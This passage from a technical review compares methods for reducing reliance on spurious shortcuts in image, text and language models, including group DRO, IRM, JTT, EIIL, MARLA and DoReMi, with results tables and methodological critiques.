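- Follicles: is an ovarian follicle growing? The shortcut is its size.

Every task except Follicles had two versions, making nine datasets in total. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of each class. In the asymmetric version, it matched the label in 98% of one class and half of the other. Each version had 800 training and 200 validation images, so a minority group had eight training images and two validation images. Follicles kept its natural proportions, with 93 training images in the smallest group.

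In each case, Delzer and Bender started with a ResNet-18 network trained by ERM without pretraining and applied five corrections to that same biased network. Two were group DRO and last-layer retraining. The other three use explanations of the model's behaviour. P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the shortcut and removes it. RR-ClArC finds the same direction and penalises the network for being sensitive to it. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters images just enough to change the network's prediction. If a teacher judges that the true class hasn't changed, CFKD adds the altered image to the training set with its original label.

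The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data when the methods that need group labels had the correct ones.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 50.3% | 4.8% | 88.3% | 53.6% | 37.3% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 58.8% | 50.0% | 78.0% | 81.0% | 63.0% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 4.8% | 34.1% | 51.2% | 32.6% | 27.6% |
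| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0% | 42.7% | 1.5% | 84.4% | 65.4% | 14.3% |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2% | 39.4% | 35.8% | 52.1% | 55.8% | 38.8% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6% | 43.0% | 41.8% | 67.9% | 66.1% | 55.8% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2% | 53.9% | 23.0% | 45.9% | 68.7% | 62.6% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1% | 75.6% | 60.5% | 36.2% | 54.9% | 65.3% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 66.7% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

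Group DRO improved on ERM in eight of the nine cases, by as much as 48.5 points on symmetric Squares but only one or two points on Blond. At least one explanation-based method beat Group DRO on seven datasets, but Group DRO had the best score on asymmetric Camelyon17, where CFKD did worse than the uncorrected network.

Group DRO also beat last-layer retraining on seven datasets, although the two had performed nearly equally on the usual image benchmarks. Delzer and Bender had no spare data for retraining, so they reused balanced subsets of the training images, with only 32 images in most cases. The network usually classified all of these correctly before retraining, which left almost no error to correct.

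The same problem probably slowed group DRO, since its group weights hardly change when every group's loss is close to zero. It often needed several hundred epochs and a strong penalty on the model's weights. Training with group DRO from the start might have given different results.

CFKD's advantage also needs qualifying, because the method had access to reliable judgements about minority examples that the others lacked. These came from its teacher, a network trained on a version of the data with equal groups, which stood in for a human expert. CFKD did not need group labels. A hospital with a specialist available to review the altered images could provide similar judgements.

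With two validation examples in a minority group, the measured accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Delzer and Bender chose the final models by average accuracy over the four groups, so a single minority image could change a model's score by 12.5 points. This may explain the one case in which group DRO lowered worst-group accuracy, from 7.3% to 4.8% on symmetric Smiling. When they repeated that run with group labels inferred from heatmaps, group DRO reached 40.8%, even though only 20% of the images assigned to one of the minority groups belonged there. Worse labels should not help, so the difference is more likely due to chance in model selection.

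Delzer and Bender discuss IRM but did not test it, so its performance with eight minority examples is unknown. Their symmetric and asymmetric versions were separate datasets, so no network trained on two environments that differed in how reliable the shortcut was.

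## What can be done without group labels?

Most developers lack the group labels that group DRO requires and the environments that IRM requires. Labelling groups can be laborious. In CivilComments, for example, someone has to mark every identity that each comment mentions. Often nobody knows which shortcut a model will learn, and people may not want to disclose attributes such as race. Researchers have therefore tried to infer groups or environments from the training data, usually by looking at which examples a model trained with ERM gets wrong.

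### Training again on the first model's mistakes

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) proposes a simple method, known as JTT:

1. Train a network with ERM for a limited number of epochs.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies, called the error set.
3. Build a new training set that repeats each example from the error set many times and includes every other example once.
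4. Train a second network on this set with ERM.

The first network's training has to stop early, because a network that fits all the training data makes no errors to collect. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with the older method Learning from Failure for comparison.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
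| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO, ranging from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. On CelebA, its average accuracy was 88.0%, compared with 92.9% for group DRO and 95.6% for ERM.

On Waterbirds, the error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. But about half of the set was waterbirds on water, for which the shortcut gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues suspect that the first network misclassified these because waterbirds are the rarer class. Removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%, so part of JTT's gain comes from balancing the classes. Replacing every image in the error set with a random one from the same group left accuracy almost unchanged, at 86%. JTT therefore seems to work as a rough form of group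 reweighting.

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) introduced Learning from Failure, which trains two networks at the same time and assumes that a shortcut does harm only if it is easier to learn than the core feature. To test this assumption, they gave each of the ten MNIST digits its own colour in 99% of the training images. A network trained to recognise the digit scored 50.3% on test images with unrelated colours, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased data. A network trained to recognise the colour scored about 100% whichever data it was trained on. When the shortcut did harm, the network first fitted the images that matched the shortcut, while its loss on the exceptions initially rose.

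The method deliberately makes the first network biased, using a loss that emphasises examples it already classifies confidently. The second network weights each example by

$$\frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B + \ell_D}$$

where $\ell_B$ is the biased network's loss and $\ell_D$ is its own. An image that follows the shortcut might have losses of 0.05 and 0.5, which gives a weight of 0.09. An exception with losses of 3 and 1 gets a weight of 0.75. When the colour matched the digit in 99.5% of training images, this raised accuracy on unbiased test images from 35.3% to 63.4%. Group DRO, which had the colour labels, scored 59.7%.

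### Inferring environments

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) uses a biased model to create the environments that IRM needs. The method, EIIL, starts with a fixed reference model, usually one trained with ERM. It then searches for the split of the training examples into two environments that maximises this model's IRMv1 penalty. Finally, it trains a new model on those environments with IRM or group DRO.

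Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference model for Colored MNIST uses only colour, splitting the images into two environments by whether their colour matches their label violates invariance as much as possible. Colour then predicts the label correctly 100% of the time in one environment and 0% in the other, a much stronger contrast than the 80% and 90% in the original environments. IRM's test accuracy was 68.4% with the inferred environments and 65.5% with the original ones, but this difference is within the variation between runs.

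On Waterbirds, group DRO with the inferred environments as groups reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.7%, compared with 60.3% for ERM and 84.6% for group DRO with the true groups. Reference models that had not finished training worked better, probably because networks learn the background early.

EIIL fails if the reference model has learned the core feature. Creager and colleagues varied the label noise in Colored MNIST, which determines whether ERM relies on colour or shape. With more than 20% of labels flipped, EIIL matched or beat IRM. With less than 10% flipped, ERM learned shape and did well. EIIL did badly because it built environments that discouraged the use of shape. EIIL worked at every noise level when given a hand-coded reference model that used only colour. A developer therefore needs some reason to believe that ERM has learned a shortcut before using EIIL to remove it.

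### Why pooled data are not enough

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that no method can avoid this kind of assumption. Their example compares Colored MNIST with a reversed version in which colour is the core feature and shape is the shortcut. The table shows how often each feature matches the label.

| Dataset | Feature | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
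| Colored MNIST | Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| | Colour | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Reversed version | Shape | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| | Colour | 85% | 85% | 85% |

In both datasets, the two features mismatch the label independently of each other within each environment. The pooled data are therefore identical: both features match the label in 63.75% of examples, only the colour does in 21.25%, only the shape in 11.25%, and neither in 3.75%. Environment labels make the difference between the datasets obvious, but an algorithm given only the pooled examples must learn the same thing from both, even though it should rely on shape in one and colour in the other.

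Lin and colleagues trained networks on both versions. At test, the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Uses environment labels | Colored MNIST | Reversed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL discouraged the use of colour in both cases. The general theorem is that for any pooled dataset of this kind, some other process could have produced the same data with different invariant features. Label-free methods can still succeed on a given dataset if the shortcut is what a network learns first, which is plausible for photographic backgrounds. The pooled data can't confirm this.

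The same problem arises with graph data, such as molecules. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) found that two methods for inferring environments failed to recover the true ones and did worse than ERM.

Lin and colleagues propose dividing the examples into environments using extra information recorded with each one, such as the time or place of a photograph. They train one network to choose the division, using only this information, so as to maximise the invariance penalty, while they train the main model to reduce it. For this to identify the core features, the extra information must meet two conditions. It must add nothing to the prediction of the label once the core features are known, which rules out using the label itself. It must also allow some division in which each shortcut's link to the label changes between environments.

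They tested the method on a CelebA task in which gender was a shortcut for predicting whether a person was smiling. They withheld the gender labels but supplied other attributes, such as "young" and "eyeglasses". Accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6% with one attribute, the same as ERM's, but rose to 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM reached 75.0% with environments based on gender. Recording extra attributes when collecting data is therefore a precaution that takes little effort, even if nobody yet knows which shortcut they might expose.

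### Using a few group labels

A developer who knows the shortcut can label it in a small part of the data and extend those labels to the rest. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, train a classifier on the labelled examples to predict the shortcut, such as the background. The classifier's predictions then give each training image a probability of belonging to each group. If an image of a waterbird has a 70% chance of showing land, 70% of its loss counts towards waterbirds on land and 30% towards waterbirds on water. Splitting the loss also suits images that show both land and water.

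With group labels for only the validation set, the new method scored 91.0% on the worst group of Waterbirds and 90.0% on that of CelebA. Group DRO with labels for all the training data scored 90.7% and 88.7%, about equal given the variation between runs. With labels for only 5% of the validation set (about 60 images for Waterbirds and 988 for CelebA), the new method still scored 89.2% and 89.4%.

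Predicting people's group membership raises a privacy problem if they have chosen to withhold it. Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022) avoid this in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*. They consider every assignment of the unlabelled examples to groups that roughly matches the estimated group sizes, and train against the one with the highest loss. In practice, that assignment tends to put high-loss examples in small groups that already have a high weight.

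Lokhande and colleagues found much smaller gains than Ghosal and Li. With group labels for 508 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images, only five of them from the smallest group, minority accuracy was 65%. ERM scored 60%, group DRO scored 44% when trained on the labelled images alone, and group DRO with all the labels scored 83%. An older method that used no group labels during training also reached 65%. Model selection may explain part of the difference between the two papers. Ghosal and Li chose models by worst-group accuracy, while Lokhande and colleagues shortlisted the five settings with the best overall accuracy and then picked the one that did best on the minority group.

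### The group labels in the validation set

JTT uses no group labels for training, but Liu and colleagues used them to choose the length of the first stage, the number of repetitions and the other settings. They did the same for Learning from Failure. When they chose the settings by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy collapsed:

| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | Waterbirds, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average |
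|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

Without group labels in the validation set, both methods did worse than ERM tuned with those labels (72.6% and 47.2%). Choosing hyperparameters by average accuracy usually led to weaker penalties and longer training, which let the network fit all the training examples.

ERM also benefits from validation labels. In Idrissi and colleagues' study, thoroughly tuned ERM came within two points of JTT's scores on both Waterbirds and CelebA. The two studies differ in other ways, but much of JTT's apparent advantage over ERM on these datasets may come from tuning.

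The validation set can be small. JTT still scored 86.9% on Waterbirds when Liu and colleagues tuned it on 119 labelled images, but its score fell to 76.0% with half as many. However, the Waterbirds validation set is balanced, so those 119 images would include about 13 waterbirds on land, compared with one or two in an ordinary random sample.

### Choosing a model without any group labels

Selecting a model by its worst-class accuracy needs no group labels, but it can miss a shortcut that works equally well for every class. Other methods infer groups for validation as well as for training. In *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) train a network on images without their labels, then fit a simple linear classifier to the network's features. They expect this limited classifier to rely on the shortcut, so they use its predictions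 in place of the missing shortcut labels.

While training the main network, Tsirigotis and colleagues add a term to its outputs that reflects how common each class is among images with the same biased prediction. If 85% of the images that the biased classifier calls waterbirds are waterbirds, this term already favours "waterbird" for those images, so the main network gains little by learning the background. They remove the term when the model is used. They also use the biased predictions to decide which model to keep. They report that their method matches or beats methods that use group labels for validation. It was also the only one to improve consistently on ERM when some combinations of shape and colour were missing from the training data.

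*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi and Asadollahzadeh, 2024) retrains a model on a balanced mix of examples with high and low losses under ERM. It chooses settings by accuracy in the worst inferred environment, and reports near-optimal worst-group accuracy. This selection rule depends on whether the inferred environments expose the right shortcut.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) suggests that selecting the right data may be enough. Fazla and Hashemi briefly train one network to rely on the shortcut, then train another to learn what the first one missed. For each image, the first network's average loss measures how hard the shortcut is to learn, and the second's measures how hard the core feature is to learn. The method first selects images on which the first network has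 a high average loss, then fills the remaining places from the other images. When the selection is small, it fills those places with images from across the range of core difficulty. Fazla and Hashemi then train an ordinary ERM network, with balanced classes, on the selected images, which make up 10% of the data.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ERM, all the data | 81.2% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
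| Group DRO, with group labels | 91.4% | 74.1% | 71.3% |
| ERM on the selected 10% | 91.9% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

The 10% figure suits Waterbirds particularly well. It selects about 480 images, twice the 240 in which the bird and background don't match, so a selection that included all 240 would be evenly split between matches and mismatches. The exact proportion doesn't seem critical, since selecting 20% still gave 90.6%.

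Fazla and Hashemi did no tuning or early stopping, so they avoided the direct use of group labels that inflated JTT's results. But they took their training settings from earlier studies of similar benchmarks, and those studies may have used group labels to find them. A developer with a new dataset would have no such settings to copy. The method also assumes that the biased network learns the shortcut first. On data like the reversed Colored MNIST, where the easier feature is the correct one, the method would probably favour images with misleading colours and train the final model to rely less on colour.

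## Do the results carry over to large pretrained models?

The standard comparisons of IRM and group DRO use ResNet-50 or BERT, which are small compared with current models. Billions of web images probably include cows on beaches and waterbirds on land, so a model pretrained on them might not need a special training objective to recognise these cases. But web data also contain spurious correlations, and a pretrained model can still learn new ones when a developer fine-tunes it on biased data.

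### Image-text models

CLIP and similar models learn to match images with their captions. To classify an image, the developer writes a short description of each class, and the model picks the one closest to the image. This "zero-shot" use involves no training on the task, so any shortcut must come from pretraining.

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public vision-language models on CelebA and UrbanCars. UrbanCars contains images of city and country cars with two shortcuts, the background and a second object such as a traffic light or a cow. One SigLIP model reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.2% on CelebA and 86.4% on UrbanCars. Its CelebA score is about the same as the 88.9% that Sagawa and colleagues got by training with group DRO and group labels.

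Good pretraining can therefore match group DRO on a familiar benchmark, but using a larger model does not reliably achieve this. The table gives rank correlations across the 194 models, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

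In 26 comparisons where only the model's size changed, the larger model scored on average 2.6 points higher on ImageNet, but 0.6 points lower on CelebA's worst group and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars' worst group. The UrbanCars results were almost evenly split, though, with the larger model doing better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13.

Sarridis and colleagues also credit data curation with gains of up to 25 points. This figure comes from UrbanCars, where models trained on one curated dataset averaged 78.7% and those trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size averaged 54.1%. However, the models in these averages differ in design as well as data. The study also includes another dataset and a filtered version of it. Models trained on each averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, although those trained on the filtered version did far better on ImageNet and CelebA.

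Low zero-shot scores don't always mean that a model relies on the background. In one SigLIP2 series, UrbanCars scores fell from 82.4% to 34.4% and then rose to 50.4% as the models grew. A model that prefers the description "truck" to "sedan" would also do badly on some group, whatever the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) raises a related objection to CounterAnimals, an earlier test that sorted animal pictures into easy and hard sets by CLIP's own accuracy, since a picture can be hard for reasons other than its background.

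Accuracy on separate UrbanCars groups is more informative. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when both shortcuts pointed to the right class, but 0.16 when both pointed to the wrong one. For the amount of training data, the correlations were 0.53 and 0.54. We would expect this if larger models made more use of context while more data helped models recognise the car itself.

### Multimodal models that answer questions

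Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for shortcuts in models that answer questions about images. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in sunshine and the model says it is raining. The researchers started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and human reviewers picked out the errors that a misleading cue might explain. For each of these questions, the researchers generated ten images with the cue and ten without it. They kept the 124 questions for which the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 points in at least one of three models.

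| Model | Ordinary questions | Generated images with the cue | Original 124 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 85.5% | 50.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 47.0% | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.6% | 34.6% | 20.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.8% | 37.4% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 78.2% | 38.1% | 31.5% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

GPT-4o's 15.3% is low because the questions were chosen from its own mistakes. But o3, Claude and Llama weren't used to select the questions and still did far worse with the misleading cues, so different models evidently share many of these shortcuts. The test doesn't measure how common such errors are. The 124 confirmed cases are about 1% of GPT-4o's mistakes, though the strict filtering must have missed others. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't describe models in use at the end of 2026.

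Warning GPT-4o about misleading cues raised its accuracy on the generated images from 42.9% to 58.1%. Fine-tuning on generated images produced a larger gain. Yang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on some of the shortcuts and tested it on others. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 45.6% after training on the original questions, and to 78.4% after training on the generated images, though there were ten times as many of those.

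This was ordinary fine-tuning on examples where the shortcut fails, without group DRO or an invariance penalty. It also reduced performance on ordinary questions by 14%. The model may partly have learned to avoid the obvious answer, much as some networks on Colored MNIST learned to predict against the colour.

### Fine-tuning on biased data

Developers often adapt large models by training a small correction of limited rank, meaning one that can change the model in only a few directions. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, use the same idea against shortcuts. Their method, MARLA, has four steps:

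1. Train a model with ERM on 80% of the training data.
2. Give each example in the other 20% a weight proportional to $e^{\gamma(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label and $\gamma$ is a constant to tune.
3. Find the few directions in the model's features along which the weighted examples vary most.
4. Train a correction to the model's outputs that can use only those directions.

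Without group labels, MARLA raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 69.1% to 90.1% on Waterbirds and from 57.6% to 82.8% on CelebA. Those ERM baselines are weak, since Idrissi and colleagues had reached 85.5% and 79.7% by tuning ERM on group labels. On MultiNLI, MARLA beat ERM by 3.3 points without group labels, but when both were tuned with them, MARLA scored 69.6% and ERM 69.5%.

Gourabathina and colleagues also tested what happens when developers know only some of the relevant groups. They supplied one attribute, such as race, and measured accuracy on groups that also involved other attributes. The table gives worst-group accuracy for a BERT model on CivilComments and a ResNet-50 on CheXpert.

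| Dataset and known attribute | ERM | Last layer refitted, classes balanced | IRM | Group DRO | MARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments, Black | 48.0% | 62.8% | 67.0% | 66.7% | 66.1% |
| CivilComments, LGBTQ | 48.0% | 63.1% | 64.4% | 62.9% | 66.8% |
| CivilComments, Muslim | 48.0% | 61.5% | 63.6% | 63.3% | 65.2% |
| CheXpert, race | 41.7% | 71.1% | 71.4% | 69.6% | 73.4% |
| CheXpert, gender | 41.7% | 71.2% | 71.3% | 70.0% | 73.3% |

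Most of the gain that IRM and group DRO show over ERM comes from balancing the classes. IRM's largest lead over the class-balanced model is 4.2 points, and on CheXpert the two are almost equal. On a registry of heart patients, IRM scored only 44.8% with age as the known attribute, while ERM scored 91.1%.

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 methods, including IRM and group DRO, on text classifiers that could use the source of the text as a shortcut. For example, one hospital's notes might mention drug abuse more often in the training data than after deployment. They found that removing the link between source and label from the training data remained a strong baseline, which agrees with the results for group balancing on images.

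None of these studies fine-tunes a model with billions of parameters using ERM, IRM and group DRO under the same tuning budget. MARLA's tests cover only ResNet-50, BERT and small networks for tabular data.

### Group DRO for choosing pretraining data

A language model's developers must decide how much of its training text should come from web pages, books, code and other domains. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used group DRO to set these proportions, with the domains as groups. They first trained a small reference model in the ordinary way. They then trained a second small model with the objective

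$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{\alpha} \; \sum_{i} \alpha_i \left[ L_i(\theta) - L_i^{\text{ref}} \right]$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the weight of domain $i$, $L_i(\theta)$ is the second model's loss on it and $L_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's loss. Subtracting the reference loss stops a domain from dominating just because its text is hard to predict, the same problem that Słowik and Bottou raised about noisy groups. Finally, Xie and colleagues discarded both small models and trained a large one with ordinary training on a mixture that used the average domain weights.

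The small models had 280 million parameters and the large one had 8 billion. On The Pile, a collection of 22 domains, DoReMi raised average accuracy on five question-answering and text-completion tasks by 6.5 points over the default mixture. Its model matched the default model's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. The share of general web text rose from 11% to 61% and that of ArXiv papers fell from 10.5% to 0.4%, yet the model predicted text better than the default model in every domain.

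The baseline was weak, however, because The Pile's makers had set the default proportions by judgement. Xie and colleagues also tested DoReMi on the GLaM dataset, for which other researchers had tuned the proportions on the final tasks. One round of DoReMi was no better than equal proportions, and two rounds only matched the tuned ones. Matching them is still useful, because DoReMi found its proportions without using those tasks.

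In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) re-tested DoReMi on models with 160 million parameters. Their baseline gave every domain an equal share of the training data. They measured perplexity averaged over the domains. Lower perplexity means that a model predicts text better.

| Domains in the mixture | Equal shares | Change with DoReMi |
|---|---|---|
| ArXiv, StackExchange | 16.5 | −0.3 |
| GitHub, C4 (web text) | 36.0 | +5.3 |
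| Books, StackExchange | 47.2 | −0.2 |
| ArXiv, books, StackExchange | 35.1 | −0.4 |
| Common Crawl (web text), GitHub, Wikipedia | 41.6 | +6.9 |
| All seven domains | 26.4 | +0.7 |

DoReMi's three wins are small, and two of its losses are large. A plain search over ten fixed mixtures beat it in five of the six cases, though the search took ten extra training runs and DoReMi took two. Chen and colleagues blame DoReMi's update rule, which in effect assumes that training on one domain helps only that domain. The test is also a little unfair to DoReMi because it measures average perplexity, which DoReMi doesn't minimise.

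*DataFlex* (2026) reports a more favourable re-test of DoReMi. It used models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, with the domains' natural proportions as the baseline. DoReMi lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's perplexity by about 8% with 6 billion tokens of text and by about 2% with 30 billion. It also raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but only from 25.3% to 25.8% in the smaller run. Guessing gives 25%, so these models had learned almost nothing that MMLU measures.

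In the smaller run, DoReMi also made predictions much worse on GitHub, raising the average loss per token from 2.64 to 3.42. An objective that protects the worst-off domain should prevent this, but the final model doesn't use that objective, and proportions that suit a small model may not suit a larger one. When Xie and colleagues used a proxy with 1 billion parameters instead of 280 million, most of the extra weight went to a different web domain.

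The evidence therefore doesn't show that DoReMi reliably beats a tuned mixture. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, notes that broad comparisons of mixing methods remain very difficult. *Olmix* (2026) describes another approach, used for the open language model Olmo 3. The developers trained many small models on different mixtures, fitted a formula that predicts task performance from a mixture's proportions, and solved for the best mixture.

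Even a clear win for DoReMi would be weak evidence about shortcuts, because its groups are sources of text, and none of them isolates examples in which a shortcut gives the wrong answer.

### Group DRO after pretraining

Developers also train language models on people's preferences between pairs of answers. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applied group DRO at this stage, with countries as the groups. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, and included the country in the prompt. The baseline, a standard method called IPO, minimises the average loss over all answers. The group-robust version had lower loss and higher accuracy than IPO for the country with the worst results.

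Ramesh and colleagues did not try the simple remedy of weighting each country by the inverse of its sample size in the survey experiment. They tried inverse weighting only on synthetic data, where their method still did better. It might not have helped much with the survey either. If the researchers numbered the countries in the order they list them, the worst-off were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data, so inverse weighting would have given each Japanese response the least weight. They acknowledge that their method has no significant advantage when groups are balanced and similarly difficult.

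*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defines groups by difficulty. During training, the method sorts maths problems by how often the model has recently solved them and gives more weight to groups with high losses, while the baseline weights all problems equally. On Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose by 9% to 13% in relative terms. The method could work like JTT if the unsolved problems were those on which a shortcut fails, but the experiment measured maths accuracy, not reliance on a shortcut.

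The worst-off group can also change quickly during such training. Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, used data sources as groups and found that the worst one changed an average of 41 times per 1,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning. Their method adds a bonus to the recent loss of sources it hasn't checked lately, then chooses the source with the highest total. They report better worst-group results than standard sampling methods, with almost no overhead. Because the baselines are sampling methods, the comparison doesn't establish how well a carefully tuned fixed mixture would do.

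### Length and style in reward models

Reward models, which score answers during training, can also learn shortcuts. Suppose people prefer the longer of two answers in 70% of comparisons. A reward model that always scores the longer answer higher would match their preference 70% of the time, but never when they prefer the shorter answer. A language model trained on its scores would learn to write longer answers.

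Group DRO could treat "longer answer preferred" and "shorter answer preferred" as two groups, and the same would work for a stylistic feature such as bullet points. Someone would first have to decide how much of the preference for length is spurious, since a longer answer is sometimes better because it is more complete. The gains in the preference-data experiments described above are no evidence that group DRO would make a reward model indifferent to length, because neither experiment grouped its data by length. Ramesh and colleagues grouped theirs by country and trained no separate reward model, and Zang and colleagues grouped theirs by source.

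### Invariant language modelling

IRM also has a counterpart for language models. In *Invariant Language Modeling* (2021), Peyrard and colleagues continued training existing language models, treating each source of text, such as encyclopedias, news or social media, as an environment. The baseline was the same continued training with ERM.

They used IRM-games, a variant that replaces the gradient penalty with a game between classifiers. *Domain Generalization* (2022) explains that the environments share the main body of the language model, but each has its own output layer for predicting words. All the output layers contribute to every prediction, whichever environment the text comes from. The aim is a shared representation that suits all the environments. This method changes the representation itself, whereas Grunenwald and colleagues froze the language model and trained only a linear classifier.

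Peyrard and colleagues report that in controlled experiments their method ignored specific spurious correlations without harming overall performance, and needed almost no extra computation. However, natural sources of text may not differ in the way IRM requires. For example, comparing news with encyclopedias can't reveal a stereotype that is equally common in both.
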